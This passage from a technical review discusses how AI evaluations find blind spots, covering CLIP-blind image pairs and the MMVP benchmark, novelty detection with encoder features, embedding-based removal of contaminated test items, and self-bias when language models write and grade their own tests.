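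### Pairs on which two encoders disagree

The best-known example concerns multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures. In 2023, most open models of this kind joined a ready-made image encoder, usually CLIP, to a language model through a small adapter. OpenAI had trained CLIP to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. The multimodal models made surprisingly simple mistakes, and Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) suspected in *Eyes Wide Shut?* that CLIP was part of the cause.

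To find pictures that CLIP fails to distinguish, they needed a second opinion on which pictures are different. They used DINOv2, an encoder that learned from images without any text, and searched ImageNet and a collection of web images for pairs a, b with

cos_CLIP(a, b) > 0.95 and cos_DINOv2(a, b) < 0.6

They called these CLIP-blind pairs. People then picked out a visual detail that differed within each pair and wrote questions about it, such as whether a dog faces left or right or whether a butterfly's wings are open. The resulting benchmark, MMVP, has 150 pairs and 300 questions, one for each picture. Each question offers two answers, and a model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both questions correctly, so guessing would earn 25%. If the same question has opposite answers for the two pictures, a model that gives the same answer for both gets one question right but earns no credit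 for the pair.

Four volunteers answered 95.7% of the questions correctly on average. This means they got between 91% and 96% of pairs right, depending on how often their mistakes fell in the same pair. OpenAI's GPT-4V got 38.7% of pairs right. Google's Gemini was also above chance, but the other models scored below 25%.

Tong and colleagues then gave the questions to GPT-4, which sorted them into nine visual patterns, including orientation, counting, text and viewpoint. To see whether larger encoders would do better, they built a companion test, MMVP-VLM, with 15 pairs of pictures for each pattern. An encoder has to match the two pictures in each pair to the right captions. Ten CLIP-style encoders scored between 19.3% and 39.3%. Greater size and more training data helped with only two patterns, "color and appearance" and "state and condition". The largest encoder, with 5 billion parameters,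 scored 33.3%, which was lower than the score of an encoder a fifth of its size.

*Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) warns against interpreting the scores for single patterns individually, since one pair is worth 6.67 points. In the table in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, OpenAI's encoder scored 53.3% on colour with small images and 20.0% with larger ones, a difference of five pairs. The averages over all 135 pairs are safer to rely on.

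Those averages are also biased. *un²CLIP* (2025) points out that the pairs are adversarial to the original CLIP, so CLIP's low score of about 20% partly reflects how the pairs were found, and any other encoder has an advantage in the comparison. Even so, eight encoders from other developers, which had no part in the selection, scored below 40%. Their low scores show that CLIP-style encoders share the weakness, much as DenseNet's 2% on ImageNet-A pointed to weaknesses common to image classifiers.

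### Whether models inherit an encoder's weaknesses

A multimodal model that uses CLIP to encode images may fail wherever CLIP does. Tong and colleagues tested this by correlating CLIP's scores on each visual pattern with each multimodal model's scores on the same patterns. The correlation was 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.71 for InstructBLIP, both of which use CLIP. They concluded that CLIP's weaknesses carry over to these models.

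Each correlation is computed from only nine patterns. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.71 from nine points is compatible with a true value between about 0.1 and 0.9. The same table lists correlations of 0.79 for Google's Bard and 0.72 for Gemini, closed models whose encoders Google hadn't published, and 0.31 for GPT-4V. Tong and colleagues took Bard's figure as a sign that closed models have CLIP's limitations too. But some patterns may be harder for any model, which would produce the correlations even if the models inherited nothing from CLIP.

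Changing the encoder is a more direct test. When Tong and colleagues replaced three quarters of the CLIP features in LLaVA with DINOv2 features, its MMVP score rose from 5.5% to 18.7%, but its instruction-following score fell from 81.8 to 75.8. Alternating the outputs of the two encoders instead gave 16.7% on MMVP without that loss. With the newer LLaVA-1.5, the MMVP score rose only from 24.7% to 28.0%, a gain of five pairs.

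DINOv2 has an unfair advantage here, because every pair in the test is one that its embeddings separate. Tong and colleagues also tried MAE, another encoder trained on images alone, which wasn't used to choose the pairs. It scored 27.3%, one pair fewer than DINOv2. So the gain may not depend much on DINOv2's role in the selection, though differences of a few pairs are too small to settle this. *GenHancer* (Ma et al., 2025) later improved CLIP itself instead of adding a second encoder. On MMVP-VLM, its version of OpenAI's encoder scored 6 points higher than earlier attempts to improve that encoder, and Ma et al. report that multimodal models using the improved CLIP did better on visual tasks.

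### Scores since 2024

Models have improved a great deal on MMVP, but later scores are hard to compare because some evaluators count pairs of questions and others count single questions. Wizwand's *Multimodal Visual Pattern Understanding on MMVP*, a list on a website that collects benchmark results, gives Qwen 2.5 VL 77.67%. That matches 233 of 300 questions but no whole number of pairs out of 150, so the score seems to count single questions, where guessing earns 50%. It should be compared with the volunteers' 95.7% rather than GPT-4V's 38.7%.

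Other lists appear to keep the original scoring. Wizwand's *Vision Understanding on MMVP* lists BAGEL (7 billion parameters) at 69.3% and the larger LLaVA-1.5 at 30.7%. UniDFlow (4 billion parameters) reached 80.2% in February 2026, according to Wizwand's *Visual Perception on MMVP standard (test)*. These are small research models, and the strongest models of late 2026 may well score higher.

Pairs selected against one early version of CLIP are thus no longer a hard test, but current models still have visual weaknesses. On *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), a newer test for multimodal models, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 66% and 84% on three groups of tasks, and GPT-5 scored between 42% and 71%. To find difficult pairs for a current model, an evaluator would have to repeat the search with a current encoder.

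### Similar embeddings and lost information

Li, Koh and Du (2024) show in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* that CLIP often retains the difference between two pictures even when it gives them nearly the same embedding. Tong and colleagues had assumed that the difference was lost. The version of CLIP that Li, Koh and Du studied computes one summary vector for the whole picture and 576 vectors for small patches of it. The embedding used for cosine comparisons comes from the summary vector alone, but LLaVA-1.5 passes the patch vectors to its language model.

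They used a benchmark called What'sUp, which has pairs of photographs that differ mainly in how two objects are arranged, such as a mug to the left or right of a plate. On one set of left-right pairs, CLIP matched both photographs to the correct captions 1.9% of the time. LLaVA-1.5, which uses the same encoder with the same frozen weights, did so 93.2% of the time. CLIP matched 49.0% of the individual photographs correctly, so it was almost always choosing the same caption for both photographs in a pair.

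Li, Koh and Du then trained a version of LLaVA that received only the summary vector. It got 8.7% of the pairs right, compared with 68.9% for a version trained the same way with patches. The patches contained detail that a cosine between summary vectors couldn't capture. The difference was smaller on MMVP, which they converted to caption matching. CLIP scored 14.0% and LLaVA-1.5 scored 36.0%, so the language model recovers some, but far from all, of what the embedding leaves out.

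In another experiment, they turned LLaVA into an encoder that produces a single embedding from a picture and a question together. It got 95.1% of the same left-right pairs right when given a question about the objects' positions, and none when given no question. Most embeddings for selecting tests are computed without a question, because the evaluator computes them before deciding what to ask. Someone who already suspects a particular weakness could mention it in the prompt and use the resulting embeddings to select tests.

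Results on charts are similar. In *On the Perception Bottleneck of VLMs for Chart Understanding*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP on choosing between a true and a false statement about a chart. On the FigureQA dataset, CLIP was right 48.6% of the time, no better than chance. A LLaVA model built on the same frozen encoder scored 51.2%, but reached 78.4% after training on 250,000 chart examples. The training failed when random weights replaced CLIP's, so the information LLaVA used must have come from what CLIP had learned.

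Liu and colleagues suggest that the language model can use features that a cosine can't pick up because it is a simple linear comparison. Their model follows LLaVA's design, so access to the patches may explain the result equally well. They also found that the encoder still matters, since training CLIP on charts with both true and false captions before freezing it raised the model's score on FigureQA from 78.4% to 86.2%. With much more training data for the language model, the advantage shrank on other chart datasets but didn't disappear.

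*Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) argues that a high similarity between two images with opposite labels is not necessarily a mistake, because the images can share enough other content to justify it. For example, two photographs of the same breed of dog on the same kind of lawn are alike in most respects, even if the dogs face in opposite directions.

These replies weaken the explanation for MMVP's results more than the results themselves. The low scores in 2024 came from the models' answers, and people found the same questions easy. But the replies do change how much an evaluator can infer from a shared encoder. A classifier built on an encoder's patches might recognise cracked boards that the encoder's summary embedding doesn't separate from intact ones. The selecting model would then miss a difference that the tested model detects, although both use the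 same encoder. Comparing the two models' answers on a labelled sample is a better way to estimate how far their errors overlap.

### Pairs that neither encoder separates

A pair of images enters MMVP only if DINOv2 places them far apart. If neither DINOv2 nor CLIP represents cracks, photographs of a cracked board and an intact one, taken on the same bench in the same light, will have a similarity close to 1 in both encoders. The search will then miss this pair, however many photographs it covers. Swapping the encoders' roles would find pairs that DINOv2 confuses and CLIP separates, but it would still miss this one.

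The threshold of 0.6 can also exclude differences that DINOv2 does represent. DINOv2 might represent a hairline crack and still give the two boards a similarity of 0.9, since everything else in the pictures is the same. Because a pair must differ a lot overall to pass, the rule favours pairs that differ in several ways at once. Relaxing the threshold would let in subtler differences, but also many pairs that are just alike, which people would have to sort out by hand. A second encoder that differs more from the first would also help, but Koepke and colleagues found that image encoders tend to agree on which pictures are neighbours.

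People write MMVP's questions. A pair of similarities, say 0.96 and 0.55, shows that the encoders disagree but not what they disagree about. A person who looks at the two pictures can name a difference, judge whether it matters, and give the right answer. The person may also pick a difference that neither encoder represents. For example, DINOv2 might separate two photographs because of their backgrounds, while the question is about which way the dog is facing. MMVP can therefore test for a weakness that both encoders share, but only in pairs that were selected because of some other difference.

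The same freedom affects the nine patterns. GPT-4 derived them from the questions, so they reflect what people noticed and chose to ask about as well as what CLIP misses. The number of questions under each pattern is weak evidence of how common that failure is in ordinary pictures.

People have to choose the pictures as well as the questions to find pairs that neither encoder separates. What'sUp rearranges the same objects, so its left-right pairs didn't depend on having an encoder that separates them. An evaluator could similarly photograph a circuit board, crack it, and photograph it again from the same position. But somebody has to think of cracks first, which isn't necessary when searching with two encoders.

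## Detecting unfamiliar inputs with a model's features

A novelty detector flags inputs that lie far from the training data, so nobody has to name a weakness before searching for problems. Evaluators also use the same similarity calculations to remove test items that are too close to the training data.

### Building a detector

The evaluator runs the training inputs through a network and keeps the features of each one, usually the activations of the last layer before the output. A new input gets a score for how far its features z lie from the stored ones. The Mahalanobis score is

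d(x) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

where μ_c is the average of the training features in class c and Σ is the covariance matrix of the features around those averages. The minimum picks the nearest class. If the features vary independently, the formula simply divides each squared deviation by that feature's variance and adds up the results.

Suppose two independent features have variances 9 and 1, and two classes have averages (0, 0) and (10, 0). For an input at (6, 0), the value is 36/9 = 4 against the first class and about 16/9 = 1.8 against the second. Its score is the smaller value, 1.8. For an input at (0, 3), the values are 9/1 = 9 and about 20, so its score is 9. The second input gets the higher score even though it is closer to a class average in plain distance (3 units instead of 4), because training inputs often lie 4 units from their class average along the first feature but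 rarely lie 3 units away along the second.

A nearest-neighbour detector stores all the training features and scores an input by its distance to the k-th closest, where k might be 50 or 100. It doesn't assume that each class's features follow a bell-shaped distribution. However, *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) points out that the search takes a lot of extra time for every new input.

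The evaluator then needs a threshold, and often chooses one that 95% of familiar inputs pass. A single threshold fits some classes badly. In *Is it all a cluster game?*, Sinhamahapatra, Koner and colleagues (2022) found that the largest cluster of training images had almost 2.5 times the radius of the smallest. A threshold wide enough for the largest cluster also accepts inputs that lie well outside the smallest.

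Researchers often compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of new inputs caught against the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen new input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. If three familiar inputs score 1, 2 and 4 and two new ones score 3 and 5, the new input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the detector tends to score familiar inputs higher than new ones.

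### New inputs that look familiar to the network

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that these detectors measure something other than novelty, because a classifier learns features that separate its own classes, and training does not require it to learn what separates those classes from everything else. In their simplest demonstration, they trained a small network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, and it classified 95% of test images correctly. When they showed it dogs, the features almost entirely overlapped with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis detector reached an AUROC of only 0.537.

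To see how common this is, Li and colleagues took four networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and three sets of unfamiliar images: other ImageNet categories, textures, and plants and animals from the iNaturalist collection. For each combination, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, then tested it on held-out examples of each. A real detector has to be built without the unfamiliar images. On the harder sets, even the oracle could not clearly separate the two kinds. Li and colleagues attribute its remaining error to indistinguishable features and call it irreducible. That is slightly too strong, since the oracle is linear and the Mahalanobis score isn't, but a detector built without the unfamiliar images seems unlikely to do much better.

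Real detectors perform well below the oracle, and Li and colleagues attribute much of the gap to irrelevant features. They used both the new and the familiar images to reduce the features to the most useful set of between 32 and 256 combinations. This raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by over 10 percentage points on average, and it closed nearly all the gap for the two vision transformers among the four networks.

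Extra features do so much harm because their ordinary variation can hide the differences that mark an input as unfamiliar. Suppose a network has 768 independent features, each with variance 1. Familiar inputs score 768 on average, with a standard deviation of about 39. If a new kind of input differs by two standard deviations in each of ten features, its score is 40 higher on average. That is about the size of the ordinary variation, so the AUROC is roughly 0.76. If the detector used only those ten features, familiar inputs would score 10 on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, and an increase of 40 would be easy to detect.

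Nobody knows in advance which features to keep. When Li and colleagues kept the features that worked best for detecting the new ImageNet categories, the detector got worse at recognising textures and iNaturalist images.

### Larger models, ensembles and training on outliers

Li and colleagues acknowledge that larger networks with broader training detect new inputs better because they learn more kinds of features. Progress on the hard cases is slow, however. Even with the largest version of DINOv2, trained on images from across the internet, indistinguishable features accounted for more than 5% error on the new ImageNet categories. The best of six common detection methods also performed worse than the oracle at every model size.

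Ensembles flag an input when several models, or several plausible versions of one model, disagree about which of the known labels to assign. As the training data grow, the versions converge and disagree less, even though there are as many unfamiliar things in the world as before. Li and colleagues trained an approximate ensemble to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks, and found that it became worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as it received more training examples.

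A third remedy is to include outliers in training and teach the network to be uncertain about them. This improved detection on most test sets with new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look little like the outliers used. It also made the network over 10% less accurate on familiar classes in changed conditions, such as blurred images. Adding an explicit "other" class can also miss inputs unlike the outliers used in training. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It put bottles and cans in the "other" class but often failed to put hamsters and mice there, which are more like porcupines.

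Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that no algorithm can learn to detect new inputs in general, even if familiar and new inputs never overlap. Any finite set of familiar examples is compatible with too many different boundaries. Detection becomes learnable under extra conditions, such as a known minimum distance between familiar and new inputs. This may explain why detectors do well on many benchmarks, where new inputs often differ a lot from familiar ones. A detector that works on features, however, needs that minimum distance between the features, and the features of dogs and cats in the three-class network aren't separated in this way.

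### Using a separate encoder

The detector described so far uses the features of the classifier it is meant to guard. If that classifier is also the tested model, the detector will miss any difference between inputs that the model's features don't capture. An evaluator can instead use features from a separate pretrained encoder, which may well have learned to tell dogs from cats.

*Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models* (Bhuyan, 2026) gives the most detailed recent comparison. The familiar images came from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The unfamiliar images were photographs of house numbers, images from the related 100-class CIFAR-100, and CIFAR-10 images with added blur, noise and other corruptions. The table shows the AUROC of several detectors. The first uses a classifier's own features, and the others use pretrained encoders. "Density"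 means that a diffusion model estimated how probable each embedding was. This is a third way to score novelty.

| Features | Score | House numbers | Other objects | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | Mahalanobis | 0.957 | 0.830 | 0.981 |
| CLIP | Nearest neighbours | 0.930 | 0.911 | 0.921 |
| DINOv2 | Nearest neighbours | 0.978 | 0.976 | 0.867 |
| Pretrained ResNet-50 | Nearest neighbours | 0.970 | 0.775 | 0.936 |
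| CLIP | Density | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.907 |
| DINOv2 | Density | 0.868 | 0.964 | 0.569 |
| Pretrained ResNet-50 | Density | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.981 |

DINOv2 is much better than the classifier's own features at recognising other objects, but worse at recognising corrupted images. Bhuyan concludes that each encoder has its own speciality and that DINOv2 barely detects corruption because its training made it insensitive to such changes. The nearest-neighbour results don't quite support this. With the same encoder, that rule reached 0.867 on corrupted images, compared with 0.569 for the density model, so the embeddings do contain information about corruption. The weakness lay largely in the scoring rule, which an evaluator who tried only the density model would not have discovered.

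The advantage of a separate encoder was larger when the familiar images came from CIFAR-100. The classifier's Mahalanobis detector ranked CIFAR-10 images and photographs of faces as more familiar than CIFAR-100 test images, with AUROCs of 0.483 and 0.282. DINOv2 with nearest neighbours scored 0.930 and 0.909 on the same two sets.

Bhuyan also combined the three encoders, flagging an input if it was improbable enough under any one of them. The combination scored at least 0.94 on all three kinds of new image. Leaving out CLIP lowered the score on house numbers from 0.951 to 0.829, leaving out DINOv2 lowered the score on other objects from 0.943 to 0.830, and leaving out ResNet-50 lowered the score on corrupted images from 0.961 to 0.834. Different encoders therefore detect inputs that others miss. But as with the CLIP-blind pairs, the combination does not flag an input that none of the encoders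 separates from familiar ones.

Other studies also found that the choice of encoder matters. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that CLIP and DINOv2 did far better than networks trained only on ImageNet. On one fine-grained test, DINOv2 had a false-positive rate of 17%, compared with 30% for CLIP, but it did poorly on certain categories. *Foundation Visual Encoders Are Secretly Few-Shot Anomaly Detectors* (2025) compares encoders on photographs of industrial products, which is closer to the problem of cracked circuit boards. Given one normal example of each product, detectors using DINO-family encoders were good at finding defects. Those using CLIP did much worse, probably because its training with captions gave it little information about fine detail.

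Pretrained encoders may score well partly because their pretraining data already included the kinds of input being tested as "new". *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025), a survey, warns that the usual tests rely on common objects that CLIP has already seen in pretraining, and recommends specialised images such as pathology slides and satellite pictures instead. Li and colleagues found direct signs of this problem when they compared 54 models. Those first trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the new ImageNet categories were drawn, detected these categories much better than others with similar accuracy on the familiar classes.

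An encoder trained on many images of bicycles is a good choice for detecting bicycles when a driving model's training data contained none. But an AUROC of 0.97 on bicycles doesn't show that the detector would also catch an object absent from both models' training data, such as a type of circuit board that came onto the market last month.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Even a perfect novelty detector might miss inputs on which the tested model fails. For example, a model may classify a car correctly on an unusually dark night but misclassify an ordinary-looking board with a crack in it. *TrustLoRA* (2025) therefore distinguishes novelty detection, which should reject inputs from unknown classes, from failure detection, which should also reject inputs from known classes that the model misclassifies. According to *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*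 (2026), methods designed for novelty detection generally do worse at failure detection.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, ran ImageNet classifiers on 77 shifted test sets, most of them with artificial corruptions. They used AUROC to measure how well different scores separated right answers from wrong ones. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. The simplest score is the classifier's confidence, the probability it assigns to its chosen class. The table gives averages for three of the networks.

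| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |

On ViT-B/16, images far from the training features were no more likely to be misclassified than others, and when distance was measured by the Mahalanobis score, they were slightly less likely to be. On the other two networks, the Mahalanobis score helped predict errors, but less well than the model's confidence did. An evaluator without labels who wants a test full of likely failures would do better to choose the images the tested model is least confident about.

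Low confidence doesn't reveal every failure either, and it tends to miss those that come from a blind spot. Li and colleagues trained a small network on cars and trucks, and it classified dogs as trucks with the same confidence as real trucks. To find such errors, Shin and Kim combined the confidence with a second signal. They discarded the main directions in which the features vary and measured how far the remainder lay from that of training images in the predicted class. This raised the AUROC on all three networks, but by less than 0.01. Shin and Kim acknowledge that the method can't catch an input whose features are typical of the wrong class, and the dogs among the cats are inputs of this kind.

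Some new inputs don't cause failures. Li and colleagues give the example of BART trained on sentence pairs from MNLI. With a threshold that 95% of MNLI examples passed, at least 95% of SNLI examples also passed, so the threshold completely failed to detect SNLI as new. But SNLI poses the same task with sentences from image captions, so BART may well answer many of them correctly, in which case an evaluator looking for mistakes would have missed few.

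### When the flags define the shifted test set

Suppose an evaluator uses the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks as both the detector and the tested model. The pool has 9,500 images of the three known classes and 500 of dogs. At the usual threshold, the detector flags 5% of the known images (475). With an AUROC of 0.537, it might flag 7% of the dogs (35). The "unfamiliar" test set then has 510 images, 93% of them airplanes, cats and trucks. Accuracy on this set mostly measures how the network handles odd-looking images of its own classes.

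The detector treats the other 465 dogs as familiar. If the evaluator lets the network decline the flagged images and estimates its accuracy on the rest from an ordinary test of the three classes, the evaluator will report 95%. In use, the network would answer 9,490 of these 10,000 images and get about 8,570 right, or 90%. The five-point gap comes from dogs that the network classifies as cats or something else. Labelling a random sample of the unflagged images would reveal these errors, but evaluators who trust a detector have little reason to check the images it didn't flag.

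With a separate encoder that distinguishes dogs well, the flagged set would contain most of the dogs. It would still contain 475 familiar images, because the threshold fixes that number. AUROC doesn't depend on how common new inputs are, so even a detector with a high AUROC can produce a test set made up mostly of familiar inputs when new ones are rare.

Changing the detector also changes which kinds of shift the test covers. In Bhuyan's comparison, a density model on DINOv2 would flag many unfamiliar objects but few corrupted images, while one on ResNet-50 would flag far more of the corrupted images. Two teams using different detectors could therefore both report accuracy on "shifted inputs" after testing quite different kinds of shift. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) points out that a single score pushes all kinds of new input towards the same extreme, so the teams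 couldn't see this difference in their detectors' scores.

Leaving flagged inputs out of the score can also hide a model's failures. Li and colleagues point out that users often want a model to handle noisy images or scans from another hospital, not reject them. If a detector flags these inputs and the evaluator excludes them, a model that fails on them looks as good as one that handles them. The evaluator can avoid this by reporting accuracy on the flagged inputs whose classes are known, together with the share of inputs that the model declined.

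### Removing test items that resemble training data

A test item that also appears in the training data may measure memory rather than ability. Developers look for exact copies by searching for shared sequences of words, but this misses reworded or translated questions. Many therefore compare embeddings and treat a pair as a duplicate if the cosine similarity exceeds a threshold such as 0.8. They can then delete either the test item or, more often with language models, the training item, so the items that remain depend on the embedding model.

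In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works on Olmo 3, a language model with public training data. They embedded all of its post-training data and 1% of the earlier training data, retrieved the items closest to each benchmark question, and had a language model judge which were duplicates. An item counted as a duplicate if it contained everything a model needs to learn to solve the question, even if the wording was different. For example, one question in the programming benchmark MBPP is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained another program that did this by a different method.

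Between 60% and 85% of pairs with a similarity above 0.8 were duplicates, so a filter at that threshold would be wrong about 15% to 40% of the pairs it matched. It would also miss many duplicates with lower similarity. Spiesberger and colleagues tested another such filter on the MBPP duplicates they had confirmed, using the same threshold and an embedding model made for computer code. It removed 0.20% of them. All the standard methods together, including searches for shared text, removed 0.57%. On CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems, the combined methods removed 10.87%.

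The true number of duplicates is probably higher, because the judge compared each test question only with items that the first embedding model had placed close to it. Even among those, the closest item was often not a duplicate. About 76% of CodeForces problems had a duplicate among the hundred closest items in at least one part of the training data, but only 28% had one in first place.

Spiesberger and colleagues then trained three models on data in which duplicates of puzzles from MuSR, a reasoning test, were about as common as they estimate natural duplicates to be. Accuracy on other MuSR puzzles was 10 to 11 points higher than after training without duplicates. In a separate experiment, training on the non-duplicates with the most similar embeddings barely changed the MuSR score. High similarity is therefore a poor sign of the duplication that inflates scores, and Spiesberger and colleagues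 recommend replacing similarity thresholds with a small model trained to recognise duplicates.

Several developers use embeddings only to make a shortlist. For *MegaScience* (2025), a collection of science questions, the developers retrieved the five most similar test questions for each training question and passed the pairs to a language model. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) explains that embedding models rate texts about computer security as similar because they share so many terms. Its developers raised their similarity threshold to 0.8 to avoid false matches and had a language model check some of the rest.

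The most thorough account is in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two of Nvidia's language models. The developers shortlisted pairs by shared text and by embedding similarity, which they describe as good at finding paraphrases but biased by similar style. A language model then judged each pair. To test the procedure, they mixed over 10,000 altered versions of questions from two benchmarks, including paraphrases and translations, with a similar number of harmless texts. The judge identified 87.5% of the altered questions from one benchmark and 79.1% from the other, and wrongly flagged one harmless text. In the real training data, it found severe contamination in only about 3% of the shortlisted pairs, so deleting everything on the shortlist would have removed much legitimate material. Natural duplicates that share a method but not a text may be harder to recognise than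 these altered questions.

A similarity filter can also wrongly remove the test items that would expose a blind spot. Suppose a circuit board is photographed before and after it cracks. If the first photograph is in the training data and the encoder doesn't represent cracks, the filter will remove the second from the test set as a duplicate. People should therefore look at the items the filter marks for removal, especially pairs with different labels.

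## Letting a model write the test inputs

When published tests may have leaked into the training data, an evaluator can have a language model write new ones. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025) describes BenchMaker, a system that produces a question and its answer for about half a cent. But the test then contains only the kinds of questions the model tends to generate.

### From prompt to test

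Usually the evaluator prompts a model for test inputs, often with reference answers, and filters out the poor ones. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, did this with GPT-4 Turbo for two reading tests originally written by people. CondaQA asks what follows from a negated statement in a passage, and DROP asks questions that need steps such as counting or subtraction. When given the instructions for the original human annotators, the model produced many invalid questions, so Gill and colleagues developed their own procedure, which for CondaQA worked roughly as follows.

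1. Give the model a Wikipedia passage, and have it identify the negated statement and consider its implications.
2. Have it write eight questions.
3. Check each question with further model calls, for example on whether it concerns the negation without restating it.
4. Keep the first question that passes every check.

In the final samples, one of the researchers judged 73% of the CondaQA questions and 89% of the DROP questions valid, so people still had to remove the invalid ones.

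The probability that an input x enters such a test is proportional to

P(x | prompt) · a(x)

where P is the probability that the model writes x and a(x) is the probability that the filter accepts it. If P is zero, no filter can bring x into the test. Prompts that ask for many topics and styles spread P more widely, but the model still decides what goes into "a short, humorous text about renewable energy".

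### The writer's advantage

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model gains on a test it wrote. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts for every language direction, from prompts that gave a randomly chosen topic, style and length to keep the texts varied. All three models then translated all the texts. The main results come from translating Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo into English.

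Let θ_io be the average rank of model i's translations on the test made by model o, where 1 is best. With n models, the self-bias of model i is

bias_i = θ_ii − (1/(n − 1)) · Σ_{o≠i} θ_io

A model's self-bias is its rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other models' tests. A negative number means that the model does better on its own test. For example, Claude's average rank was 1.123 when it wrote and graded the test, 1.564 when Gemini did and 1.782 when GPT did. The average of the last two is 1.673, so Claude's self-bias was 1.123 − 1.673 = −0.55.

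| What the model did | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the texts | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Wrote the texts and graded the translations | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |
| Graded translations of human-written texts | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |

In the first row, an independent translation metric did the grading. In the second, every model ranked itself first. Xu and colleagues conclude that the biases from writing and grading compound, and self-bias was larger for all three models when they did both than when they only wrote. But for Gemini and GPT, it was larger still when they only graded. The human texts were different, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that grading distorts the ranking more than writing does.

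With no outside measure of quality, the formula treats the rankings from the other models' tests as correct, but those tests also favour the models that wrote them. For example, three equally good models should each have an average rank of 2. If each model ranks first on its own test and averages 2.5 on the other two, the formula gives 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, although the model is only one place above its expected rank on its own test. The figures in the table therefore probably overstate the advantage.

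### How a model's habits enter the test

To see whether each model had a recognisable way of writing, Xu and colleagues used chrF, a score from 0 to 100 for how many short sequences of letters two texts share. For each text, they found the five most similar texts by a given model and averaged their scores. In Bemba, each model's texts were more similar to one another, even on different topics, than to the other two models' texts. In English there was no clear difference.

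Gemini got stuck repeating the same words, sometimes dozens of times, in 22.3% of its Bemba and Aymara texts. GPT did so in 5.8% of its texts, and Claude in none. Gemini was slightly better than the others at turning its own broken texts into normal English, though it usually failed too. So about a fifth of the test made from Gemini's texts partly measured how well a model recovers from Gemini's mistakes.

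Having a model write a reference translation along with each text made the texts easier to translate. For Gemini's Bemba texts, the error score was 2.73 with a reference and 8.49 without one. For Claude's, it was 3.89 and 4.07. Xu and colleagues attribute this to models avoiding texts they can't translate well. But the effect was largest for Gemini, which produced the most broken texts, so Gemini may instead have gotten stuck less often when it also had to write a translation. Leaving out the references didn't remove the self-bias, which grew from −0.617 to −0.763 for Claude in Bemba.

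More varied texts brought self-bias somewhat closer to zero. From each model's 200 texts, Xu and colleagues picked the 50 least like the model's other texts and the 50 most like them. When the models only wrote the test, self-bias was −0.170 on the varied texts and −0.240 on the repetitive ones for Gemini, −0.195 and −0.296 for GPT, and 0.045 and −0.205 for Claude. When the models also graded, GPT's self-bias barely changed and Claude's remained at −0.600.

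These languages are an extreme case, because the models wrote them poorly. When the same models wrote English texts for translation into Bemba or Aymara, self-bias never exceeded 0.15 in either direction. For translation from Chinese into English, all the scores were nearly perfect, which left little room for bias. On open-ended chat prompts, Gemini's and Claude's self-bias was near zero in English and clearly negative in Bemba. GPT's was about −0.2 in both, so poor command of a language isn't the whole explanation. Newer models may write Bemba well enough to reduce the problem.

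### Style, topics and wrong answer keys

*SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) does use an outside measure. It divides a model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models, which corrects for differences in test difficulty. A model's self-bias is this ratio on the test it wrote minus the ratio on a human-written test. If a model scores 72% on its own test and 66% on the human-written one, and the reference models average 60% on both, its self-bias is 1.2 − 1.1 = 0.1. Across seven models, the average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. The human-written tests are an imperfect baseline because some models had probably seen them in training.

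Yuan and colleagues then tried to separate the causes. To measure the effect of style, they had each model reword the human questions before answering them. To measure the effect of topic, they had OpenAI's o3-mini reword and answer each model's own questions. They chose o3-mini because human annotators would have cost too much, but its habits and mistakes also affect this estimate. To measure the effect of errors in the answer key, they had each model write the key for the human questions.

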